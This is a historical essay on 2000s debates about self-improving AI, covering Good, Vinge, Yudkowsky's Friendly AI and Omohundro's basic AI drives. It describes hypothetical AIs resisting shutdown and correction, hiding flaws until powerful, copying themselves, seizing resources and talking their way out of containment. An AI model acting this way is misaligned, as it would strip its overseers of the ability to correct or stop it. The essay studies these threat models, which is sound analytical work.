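# Early debates among AI researchers about the risks of self-improving AI, 2000 to 2009

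## Who was arguing, where, and about what

From 2000 to 2009, a small group of AI researchers, programmers, economists and philosophers argued about what would happen if an artificial intelligence could redesign itself. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved version is better at making further improvements. Some of them expected the process to accelerate beyond human control within days and to end in human extinction unless someone had first worked out how to give the AI the right goals. Others expected slower progress that the builders could steer. Most academic AI researchers expected neither outcome and took no part. The debate began on mailing lists and later spread to a blog and conferences.

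### Good, Vinge and the word "singularity"

The reasoning goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Irving John Good, a statistician then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

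I. J. Good was not a pessimist, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He addressed control only in a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but few of the AGI projects of the 2000s used that approach.

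Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He used "singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

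Vinge doubted that anyone could contain a self-improving AI. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, and competition would favour the more able machines.

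The word "singularity" was ambiguous from the start. Vinge cited an older use, by the mathematician John von Neumann, for the general acceleration of technology. By 2007 the word had at least three meanings. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), an article in the magazine *Reason*, reports a talk in which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them. One school, following Vinge, meant a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Another, whose best-known member was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, meant steadily accelerating technology. The third meant Good's feedback loop, which the debates about self-improving AI were mostly about.

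### Seed AI and Friendly AI

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length document from the Singularity Institute, the non-profit he had helped found the year before. A seed AI is a first AI, perhaps modest in ability, designed to improve itself. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent, develops advanced technology as fast as physics allows, and so gains, at least potentially, almost unlimited physical power.

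Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI that benefits people without harming them and the study of how to build one. He applied the term to AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to all the more powerful AIs that would follow. He capitalized the F to mark a technical term, since he did not mean an AI with human feelings of friendship. He left open how the designer would produce the good behaviour.

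Yampolskiy (2015) observes in his survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, that computer scientists had wanted self-improving software since their field began. Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which rewrote other rules, including the rules that did the rewriting. In practice, Eurisko mutated pieces of program code and discarded the many mutants that crashed. Yudkowsky called it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence. He had never managed to find its source code, so he relied on Lenat's papers.

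### From mailing lists to conferences

The participants first met on the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute started in the 1990s for enthusiasts of radical technological change. The list's members included Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Its archive holds about 130,000 messages, according to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

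*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves part of an exchange from September 1998 in which Hanson tried to make the idea of the singularity more precise. He examined a calculation by Yudkowsky, which assumes that computers as able as human engineers take over the design of computers and need two years to double their speed. The faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. Hanson objected that if more thinking shortened the doubling time, the tripling of the human population since 1930 should already have shortened it, and it had not. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the series for ever. He added that, given a Manhattan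 Project and computing power equal to a human brain's, he could build a superhuman AI within five years. Ten years later the two men still disagreed about the same feedback, in a long debate on Hanson's blog.

Some members found the Extropians list too diffuse. Yudkowsky's notice for an earlier offshoot, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), recorded the complaint that the Extropians list gave too little attention to what anyone should do now. His next list, SL4, lasted longer. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about future technology is. Rice, *Timeline of the rationality community*, dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000 and the start of the Singularity Institute to July. One early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that people on SL4 discussed all kinds of wild ideas, the biggest being artificial general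 intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the full range of problems that people can. The circle was small; the SL4 chat page promised visitors "a dozen or more people" at any hour.

People who were trying to build AGI had their own list, the AGI list, associated with the mathematician Ben Goertzel. The two lists shared readers, and arguments spread from one to the other. In May 2003, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard sent both lists his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which attacked the Singularity Institute's guidelines.

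The AGI builders also began meeting in person in May 2006, at a small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. The Singularity Institute ran the public Singularity Summits, the second of which drew about 600 people to San Francisco in September 2007. Most of the speakers hoped to build AGI or wrote about its consequences, but Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century.

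The first full research conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008. Goertzel had invited SL4's readers in *ANNOUNCEMENT: Artificial General Intelligence 2008 Conference* (2007), which listed a programme committee that included well-known academics such as Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Lenat. A workshop on social and ethical questions followed. Its organisers complained in AGI-08's *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence* that people at futurist meetings on the subject did not always know the technical details, and they wanted a better-informed discussion. Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" there, which became one of the most influential papers of the debate.

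Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, dates from November 2006. Yudkowsky also wrote there until February 2009, when he started the site LessWrong with his old posts as its first material. In March 2009 the AGI researchers held their second conference, AGI-09, in Arlington, Virginia. The programme for its closing workshop, *The Future of AI*, listed a talk by Hanson on the economics of AI and a panel on whether a "hard takeoff" was possible. Two questions in the call for papers were whether machines capable of recursive self-improvement might seize power and whether people would have a duty to obey machines wiser than they were.

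### The participants

| Participant | Background | Part in the debates |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught programmer and writer; research fellow at the Singularity Institute | Argued that an AI's goals must be right before it starts to improve itself |
| Ben Goertzel | Mathematician; head of the AGI company Novamente | Expected to learn how to make AGI safe by building it and studying it |
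| Steve Omohundro | Computer scientist with a record in machine learning | Argued that almost any goal leads an advanced AI to protect itself and acquire resources |
| Bill Hibbard | Computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison | Wanted government regulation, and AIs that learn to value human happiness |
| Richard Loosemore | Cognitive scientist and AGI developer | Disputed that an AGI would run on one explicit goal |
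| J. Storrs Hall | Computer scientist; fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | Doubted a sudden takeoff and wanted AIs with something like a conscience |
| Matt Mahoney | Computer scientist who wrote data-compression programs | Argued that a program gains little by rewriting itself in isolation |
| Robin Hanson | Economist, earlier an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA | Expected growth to spread through the economy |
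| Eric Horvitz | AI researcher at Microsoft | Convened a panel of academic researchers on AI's long-term future |

Yudkowsky was the outsider. In 1998 he described his background as mainly computer programming, with some cognitive science. But training does not predict who was worried, since Omohundro had as good a technical record as Hall and was far more alarmed.

### How fast?

The discussion that followed Hibbard's critique soon split into many threads. On 23 May 2003, Goertzel wrote that the key point was a division between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who believed in a soft takeoff (quoted in Hibbard, 2003, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). He said a hard takeoff would come from a radical insight in AI design together with a favourable run of self-improvement in one particular system, whereas in a soft takeoff people would approach true AI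 gradually.

In his 2001 glossary, Yudkowsky put the length of a hard takeoff at "days or hours". A looser definition suits most of the debate, in which a hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far greater intelligence within hours to months, and a soft takeoff takes years or decades.

Goertzel thought the speed of a takeoff mattered because it determines which safeguards are worth discussing. In a soft takeoff, regulators can inspect designs, researchers can review each other's work, and people can find mistakes in time to correct them. None of that helps if a promising machine becomes unstoppable within days. Safety then depends on what its builders put into it beforehand, which was the problem the Singularity Institute was working on. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find that prospect reassuring.

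Hibbard accepted the framing and expected a soft takeoff. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because nobody was making real progress on connecting a program's symbols to the experience of seeing, hearing and touching things. After that, he expected it to take years or decades more for intelligence to increase sharply, since even a very capable machine would need long experience to acquire good judgement. He thought the public would notice and have time to act.

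Goertzel's line combines two ideas, though, because his hard takeoff is both fast and contained in one system. Vinge had separated these in 1998, when he ranked possible futures by likelihood. The one he thought most likely was a very hard takeoff spread across many small networked devices, which would be sudden but leave no one machine dominant. (His second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of software.) So a person could agree with Yudkowsky about speed and still reject his picture of a single AI in control of the world.

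### What AI could do in 2008

There was very little evidence to settle any of this. According to Goertzel's conference announcement, AI researchers had set out to build thinking machines, found it very difficult, and turned to programs for narrow, specific tasks. Some of these programs were superb. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, but it could only play chess.

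The projects that did aim at general intelligence were at an early stage. One paper accepted at AGI-08 describes a method for teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life, and another describes a program that answers questions inside an adventure game. At the 2007 summit, Sam Adams of IBM presented a project that aimed to match the ability of a three-year-old child. The AGI-09 organisers listed the self-driving car as a medium-term prospect and noted that it would be illegal to operate.

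No system of the time could redesign itself in any general way, and work on Eurisko had ended long before. Both sides therefore argued from first principles or from analogy with evolution, economic growth or the human brain. The evidence did little to constrain their forecasts. At the same summit where Norvig doubted the acceleration, the AGI entrepreneur Peter Voss said that AIs would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five, but ten years later nobody had built one.

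### Three positions and four questions

Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute held that a self-improving AI would probably have a hard takeoff, and that it would be fatal unless its builders had first solved the problem of its goals. Goertzel, who disagreed, later summarized their argument fairly in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In his summary, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and the resulting superhuman mind will probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that do not fit complex and fragile human values. He granted that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejected the premises. Omohundro arrived at a similar worry from the economics of rational agents.

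Goertzel, Hall, Loosemore and Hibbard thought that people could steer the development of AGI as it went along, but they were less united than the Singularity Institute. Hibbard wanted the state involved. Goertzel, who expected a semi-hard takeoff, was closer to Yudkowsky than the others were on how fast it would happen. He had also praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Most academic AI researchers held a third position. They expected no intelligence explosion and saw no urgent danger from one.

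They disagreed about four questions. The first was whether a program could keep improving itself. Good assumed that a machine able to design its equal could also design its better. Hall pointed out that this does not follow, because people might be just able to build a mind as good as their own, and that mind might also be unable to build a better one. The second question was whether, if a program could keep improving itself, one AI project would suddenly overtake the rest of the world, or rivals would copy, buy and sell the improvements as they do with other technology. The third was whether an AI could learn human values from examples, such as smiling faces and contented voices, or would learn something that only looked like them. The fourth was whether work on self-improving AI should be regulated by governments, kept secret by its builders, or opened to everyone.

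## Yudkowsky's case that self-improving AI is dangerous unless its goals are right

The fullest statement of the Singularity Institute's case from these years is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky (2006) wrote as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008. Goertzel, Hanson and Hibbard commented on the draft. Yudkowsky wrote that he had found no major earlier works to cite on the subject. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argued that few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, but someone might press it if they were sure it did something else.

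Yudkowsky's argument rests on four premises, though he did not list them in this form. Possible minds vary far more than human minds. An intelligent system does not necessarily have human values. Most goals would leave no room for people if a much more capable system pursued them. An AI may improve itself too quickly for people to correct mistakes. If all four premises are true, people must get an AI's goals right before it begins to improve itself.

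### How far minds can differ

Yudkowsky began by explaining why people are so alike. Suppose a biological adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. If the genes are independent, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so the adaptation helps almost nobody. Natural selection can therefore build complex adaptations only out of genes that nearly every member of the species already has. As a result, people differ in details but share the same basic design, which is why people in every known culture feel joy, anger and disgust and show them with the same facial expressions.

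Yudkowsky argued that nothing forces AIs to resemble people or one another. He imagined a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for all biological life. Two AI designs, he wrote, might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Bostrom later made a similar point by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem far apart but whose brains would look almost identical side by side.

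People usually predict what others will do by imagining what they would do in the same position. Yudkowsky argued that they do this with machines as well, even when they know better, and cited a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. The subjects said that God could attend to many things at once, but retold stories about God as if he did one thing at a time. Another group made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp.

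Engineers do not pick designs at random, so the variety of possible minds does not show which ones people will build. Yudkowsky's chapter is more careful on this point than Goertzel's 2010 summary, which treats an unfriendly mind as the probable result. Yudkowsky told readers not to generalize about all possible minds, and he used their variety to argue that people cannot predict an AI's behavior by empathy. Anyone who expects an AI to be friendly, including its builder, therefore needs a reason that comes from its design.

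### Intelligence without human values

Yudkowsky used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the common error of assuming that an AI will do something because it can. In his example, someone argues that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The argument ignores whether the superintelligence would have a goal of baking them. He saw the same error among pessimists who opposed building AI because it could wipe out humanity and optimists who supported building it because it could cure diseases.

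To avoid thinking of motives in human terms, Yudkowsky wrote of "optimization processes", systems that hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Natural selection is also a powerful optimization process, though it has no mind. Many biologists before the 1960s wrongly expected it to produce results that people would find pleasant.

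A common objection was that Friendly AI is impossible, because an AI that can rewrite its own code can remove any goal its makers give it. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change its goals does not give an AI a reason to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI with good goals would have the same kind of reason to keep them, but so would an AI with bad goals, however intelligent it became.

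In its modest form, this is the least disputed part of his case. Yudkowsky later asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of the premises he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge. Hibbard, one of Yudkowsky's most persistent critics, also wanted designers to choose an AI's values deliberately.

### Goals that leave no room for people

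Yudkowsky expected an AI to be indifferent to people rather than to hate them, and wrote that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI with sufficiently advanced technology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. If that goal doesn't refer to people, the AI has no reason not to use their atoms, or their food and air. In a 2004 essay he had given the example of an AI whose goal is to have people press its reward button. Such an AI might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward.

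Adding a few human values to the goal would not solve the problem, he argued in the same essay. He used the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is to an agent. Suppose that human values were a sum of hundreds of parts:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

If a programmer copies only the first ten parts into an AI, the AI will sacrifice any amount of the other 235 for a slight gain in the ten. It might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky admitted that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, but the argument holds without them, because an AI has no reason to protect anything its programmer leaves out.

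However, an AI that is indifferent to people would drive them extinct only if it kept finding uses for more matter and energy, and Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter contains no general argument that advanced AIs would do this. The thermostat, which Yudkowsky used in 2001 as the classic example of goal-directed behaviour, also has a goal that does not mention people. It threatens nobody, partly because it is weak, but also because it can bring a room to 73 degrees and then stop. Omohundro tried to supply the missing argument in his paper at AGI-08.

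### The time to correct a mistake

Programmers can rewrite an AI whenever they like while it is less capable than they are, but once it is more capable, they need its consent. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to refuse. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greatest when a flaw stayed hidden until the AI had outgrown its programmers' control. An AI can behave well throughout its development because it has only modest means of pursuing its goal, then behave very differently when it has better ones.

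He expected this change to be quick. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and he argued that physics would permit a brain that computes a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would look for the fastest way to get tools that worked at its own speed. Yudkowsky described one way that began with custom-made proteins and led to molecular machinery in about a week, though he stressed that this was only a scenario he had thought of.

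Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on watching the AI against its will, threatening it with force or keeping control of its rewards. He also thought that the first AI to pass some threshold might determine the future by itself, as humans had come to dominate the earth while their close cousins the chimpanzees had not. In that case, it would not help much if most AI researchers were careful. One project had to succeed at Friendly AI before any other succeeded at AI.

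Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming large jumps in intelligence: the assumption was cautious, it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and he thought such jumps were probable. Only the third reason is about whether such jumps will happen. He had explained the cautious assumption in *Creating Friendly AI* with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected amount, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The engineer's assumption helps ensure that the bridge is strong enough, but it is not a forecast of the traffic.

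### The analogy with the first nuclear pile

Yudkowsky used the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction to show that a sudden jump was plausible. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team produced the reaction at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite layers. Its growth depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. A chain reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. The team finished layer 57 with neutron-absorbing control rods in place. The next afternoon, Fermi had the last rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly announced that the radiation would climb without levelling off.

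Yudkowsky wrote that there is likewise a huge difference between one self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. The arithmetic supports him. At k = 0.9994, a single improvement leads to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k) ≈ 1,667

improvements in all, and then the process stops. At k = 1.0006 the sum has no limit. Yet the physicists did not cross that line by suddenly adding a lot of material. They had been adding it steadily, and the last layer was much like the ones before. Steady progress in AI research could precede an abrupt change in the same way.

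The pile took years to achieve, but once it existed, events happened on the timescale of nuclear interactions rather than human discussion. Yudkowsky also argued that expecting a slow intelligence explosion because AI research is slow is like confusing the speed of physics research with the speed of a nuclear reaction.

But this reaction was slow enough for people to follow. Its radioactivity doubled about every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book that Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, so each round in the pile lasted roughly a tenth of a second. If a round of self-improvement took a month, the same k would give one doubling in 96 years. The speed of a runaway depends on the length of a round and on how far k exceeds one, and we can't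 infer either for AI from the pile.

Counting improvements also ignores their size. If the improvements in each round were a tenth of a percent smaller than those in the round before, the total gain would be finite even at k = 1.0006. Fermi could calculate k from known physics, but in 2006 nobody had measured anything like it for a program that rewrites itself. The analogy refutes the argument that slow research must lead to a slow takeoff, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a fast one is.

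Yudkowsky and Soares now use the story mainly to argue that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood the reaction in his pile, which is a worry even if an AI improves slowly. The pile had no containment building, and young men who had dropped out of high school stacked the bricks, but Fermi's understanding kept it safe. He stopped at k = 1.0006, and the reaction would have become explosive if he had gone about 0.65 percent further.

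### From *Creating Friendly AI* to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the remedy much more than about the danger. At sixteen he believed he only needed to create a powerful self-improving AI and release it, and by his own account he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky divided the problem into three parts. "Content" meant getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, "acquisition" meant enabling it to learn what is right, and "structure" meant making it want to learn. He put most of his effort into structure. He reasoned that programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and that an AI that wanted to be Friendly could help find and repair them, while a list of prohibitions would preserve them.

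Yudkowsky proposed "volition-based Friendliness" as the content of the AI's goals. The AI would avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to prevent them, and try to fulfil people's requests. He imagined an extreme version, the "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence runs all the matter in human space as an operating system runs a computer. Killing someone without their consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He hoped that people would look back and say they had solved the problem "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin".

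Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a new goal for the AI, which was to act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He introduced the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but does not help him. The AI would work out what each person would want with better knowledge and more time to think, and act where those wishes agreed.

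The AI would consider how strong and consistent people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, consistent preference held by a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards some particular future than to prevent one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI was to stop and call a programmer, or shut down. Yudkowsky considered a further check, a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

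He described all this as an "initial dynamic", a starting process whose main task was to find out what process humanity would prefer and, if necessary, replace itself. That was why he now based it on humanity as a whole and not on each person separately. A collective process could later give everyone complete independence, but if the programmers began with independent individuals, they would have to set permanent rules for how those individuals affect one another.

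This choice leaves the design with no protection for minorities. Yudkowsky conceded that 80 percent of humanity might choose to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He still refused to include a bill of rights because he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His refusal is consistent with this choice, but it makes the whole scheme depend on people's considered wishes being decent, and he said he was not sure they were.

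Coherent extrapolated volition also describes a goal without giving a method for building it into a machine, and Yudkowsky declared part of his essay on it obsolete before he had finished writing. He separated three tasks. He thought that keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing a good goal, the subject of the essay, was harder. The hardest task was designing a framework in which the goal the programmers actually wrote down would not wipe out humanity. People still preferred to argue about the goal, so he ruled that members of SL4 could speculate about what the AI would decide only if they donated to the Singularity Institute, at ten dollars for 48 hours or a thousand dollars for a pass until the singularity.

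By then he thought that his younger self had come "not even close" to a correct theory. In June 2006 Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky had surely not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky answered that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except possibly a derivation of the value of information (how much it is worth to learn something before making a decision), which was standard material. He added that some of his criticisms of other people's methods still held, because it is far easier to see what is wrong than what is right. The exchange survives in Hibbard's reply of 15 June.

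The 2006 chapter covers the danger in detail but has very little about how to avoid it. In its conclusion, Yudkowsky doubted that a sudden influx of money would help. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant. He wanted multi-year grants for young researchers who were already interested, and expected them to need years of training before they could make progress.

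### Testing the premises

Yudkowsky argued at length that minds can vary widely and that intelligence does not guarantee good values. He mostly assumed that an AI's goals would be unlimited and leave no room for people. He relied on analogies with Fermi's nuclear pile and human evolution to argue that an AI's ability could jump suddenly, and called this conclusion an opinion that he could not back with a precise calculation. He tried to strengthen this argument in his 2008 debate with Hanson about growth.

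The Institute later admitted that its written case had gaps. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the organization on behalf of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or mistaken but not yet clearly rebutted in the Institute's writing.

Hibbard had raised two objections to a draft of the chapter. One was that Yudkowsky's example of failure, an AI that mistakes tiny smiley faces for happy people, was inconsistent because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to recognize a human being. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine could easily tell smiley faces from people, but its intelligence would not determine whether it sorted them into good and bad as its makers had hoped.

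Hibbard also objected to the demand for proof. He argued that effective learning depends on unpredictable steps such as mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas", so nobody could prove that a learning machine would stay friendly for ever. He thought a design that made friendliness more likely was about as good as anyone could get. Yudkowsky's chapter contains an answer to this, which is that engineers cannot predict what an arbitrary program will do either, but they can choose designs they can analyse. They already used machine-checked proofs to verify chips with 155 million transistors. On this view, making friendliness more likely was too low a standard if one failure could be fatal and permanent.

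That answer works only if somebody can build a powerful AI whose design allows such proofs. Hibbard more accurately predicted how people would build AI, since today's leading systems learn from data and nobody can prove much about what they have learned. Yudkowsky's worry is still at least as serious, because builders went ahead without the kind of assurance he had asked for.

Yudkowsky's conclusions are now much bleaker. In 2006 he would not argue for restricting AI researchers' use of supercomputers, but by 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a complete shutdown of AI development. In the 2025 book, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, he and Soares predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die", though they think people can still prevent it.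 He has dropped the plan for one careful project to build a Friendly AI before anyone else builds an unfriendly one.

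## Omohundro's argument that almost any goal leads to harmful behaviour

Yudkowsky had mostly assumed that an AI would keep finding uses for more matter and energy, whatever its goal. Steve Omohundro tried to derive this from economics, first at the Singularity Summit in September 2007 and then in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), his paper for AGI-08. The paper opens with the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take other people's resources.

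Omohundro used the word "drive" for a tendency that an AI will have unless something in its goals counteracts it. Nobody needs to program a drive, because it follows from the goal the AI already has. He didn't conclude that people should stop building such systems, and his own company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on a self-improving AI.

### From a goal to self-improvement

Omohundro had ten minutes to present the paper in Memphis. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The argument applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, logical rules or something else. Once the system is capable enough, it can change its own software and hardware. These changes are unusually valuable because the system makes them once and benefits for as long as it runs.

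Suppose a chess robot wins 100 games a day. If it stopped playing for ten days to rewrite its search program, it would miss out on 1,000 wins. If the new program won 101 games a day, the robot would need 1,000 days to make up the loss. A robot that expects to run for ten years should do the rewrite, but one that expects to run for two years should not. The drive to self-improvement is therefore strongest in systems whose goals reach far into the future. Omohundro's robot has such a goal, since it values the total number of games it will ever win.

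Rewriting itself is also risky for the robot, because it could accidentally change its goal and then spend the rest of its existence working for something it does not now want. It therefore has reason to study its own design closely before changing anything, and to write its goal down clearly. Its builders may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but later versions of the robot will rewrite themselves too, and they can only preserve a goal they can identify. If the robot is supposed to play checkers as well as chess, it also needs to know how much a game of each is worth.

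Omohundro thought that attempts to forbid self-improvement would fail, because a capable system would treat the prohibition as an obstacle to its goal. He instead assumed that AIs would improve themselves and asked what they would do then.

### The cost of inconsistent preferences

A utility function settles trade-offs such as the one between chess and checkers, because it gives every outcome a number. When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it can multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

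EU(a) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + p₃U(o₃) + …

This sum is the expected utility of action a. If the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, a 30 percent chance of winning 200 games has an expected utility of 60, so it is better than a guaranteed 50 wins.

Few AI programs of the time chose their actions in this way, so Omohundro had to explain why later ones would. He relied on a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and others later extended. According to the theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. But Omohundro admitted in his 2007 summit talk that it is hard to show that an AI with a complicated history will obey any particular axioms. He therefore restated the theorem in terms of "vulnerabilities", situations where an agent uses up resources and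 gets nothing it values in return (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro 2007).

His simplest example is a circular preference. Suppose that an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It starts in Chicago with $100, each move costs $1, and it always thinks moving to a city it prefers is worth the fare. It pays a dollar to go to New York, another to go to Memphis, and a third to return to Chicago, which leaves it with $97. After 33 circuits it has one dollar left, which it spends on a last trip to New York. The agent considered all 100 moves improvements, yet it has lost all its money and is in a city it likes less than Memphis.

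No utility function that gives each city a fixed number can describe this agent, because it would need

U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis),

which would make the utility of Memphis greater than itself. An agent with fixed numbers for the cities can't fall into the trap.

Inconsistent beliefs can also lose an agent money. An agent might think a horse has a 60 percent chance of winning a race and also a 60 percent chance of not winning it. The agent will then pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the horse wins, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar, whether or not the horse wins.

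Animals and people have weaknesses like these, so Omohundro had to explain why AIs would be different. He recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car, thinking it was a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this behaviour if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it only corrects mistakes that occur and harm the animal. A self-improving AI could look for mistakes it has not yet made. Omohundro expected it to remove every vulnerability it could without using too many resources, and so to come closer to maximizing expected utility.

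### Protecting the goal

Like Yudkowsky, Omohundro expected an AI to judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. An agent that loved books, for example, would not let an arsonist persuade it to burn them. Omohundro also expected an AI to protect its utility function from accidents and tampering.

Omohundro gave three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored inside the system. One is a function that refers to itself. If a system's utility is the length of time its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by overwriting the function. Omohundro thought nobody would want to build such a system. In another case, the function takes up so much memory that the system deletes parts it never expects to use.

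He credited the third exception to Carl Shulman, whose comments had led him to expand the paper. Suppose a rival can take five of the robot's processors, and the robot would lose ten more by retaliating. A robot that cares only about chess would not retaliate, so a rival who knows this can safely take the processors. But if the robot adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows the rival the new code, the rival may leave it alone. The robot would then have changed its goal in order to serve its old one.

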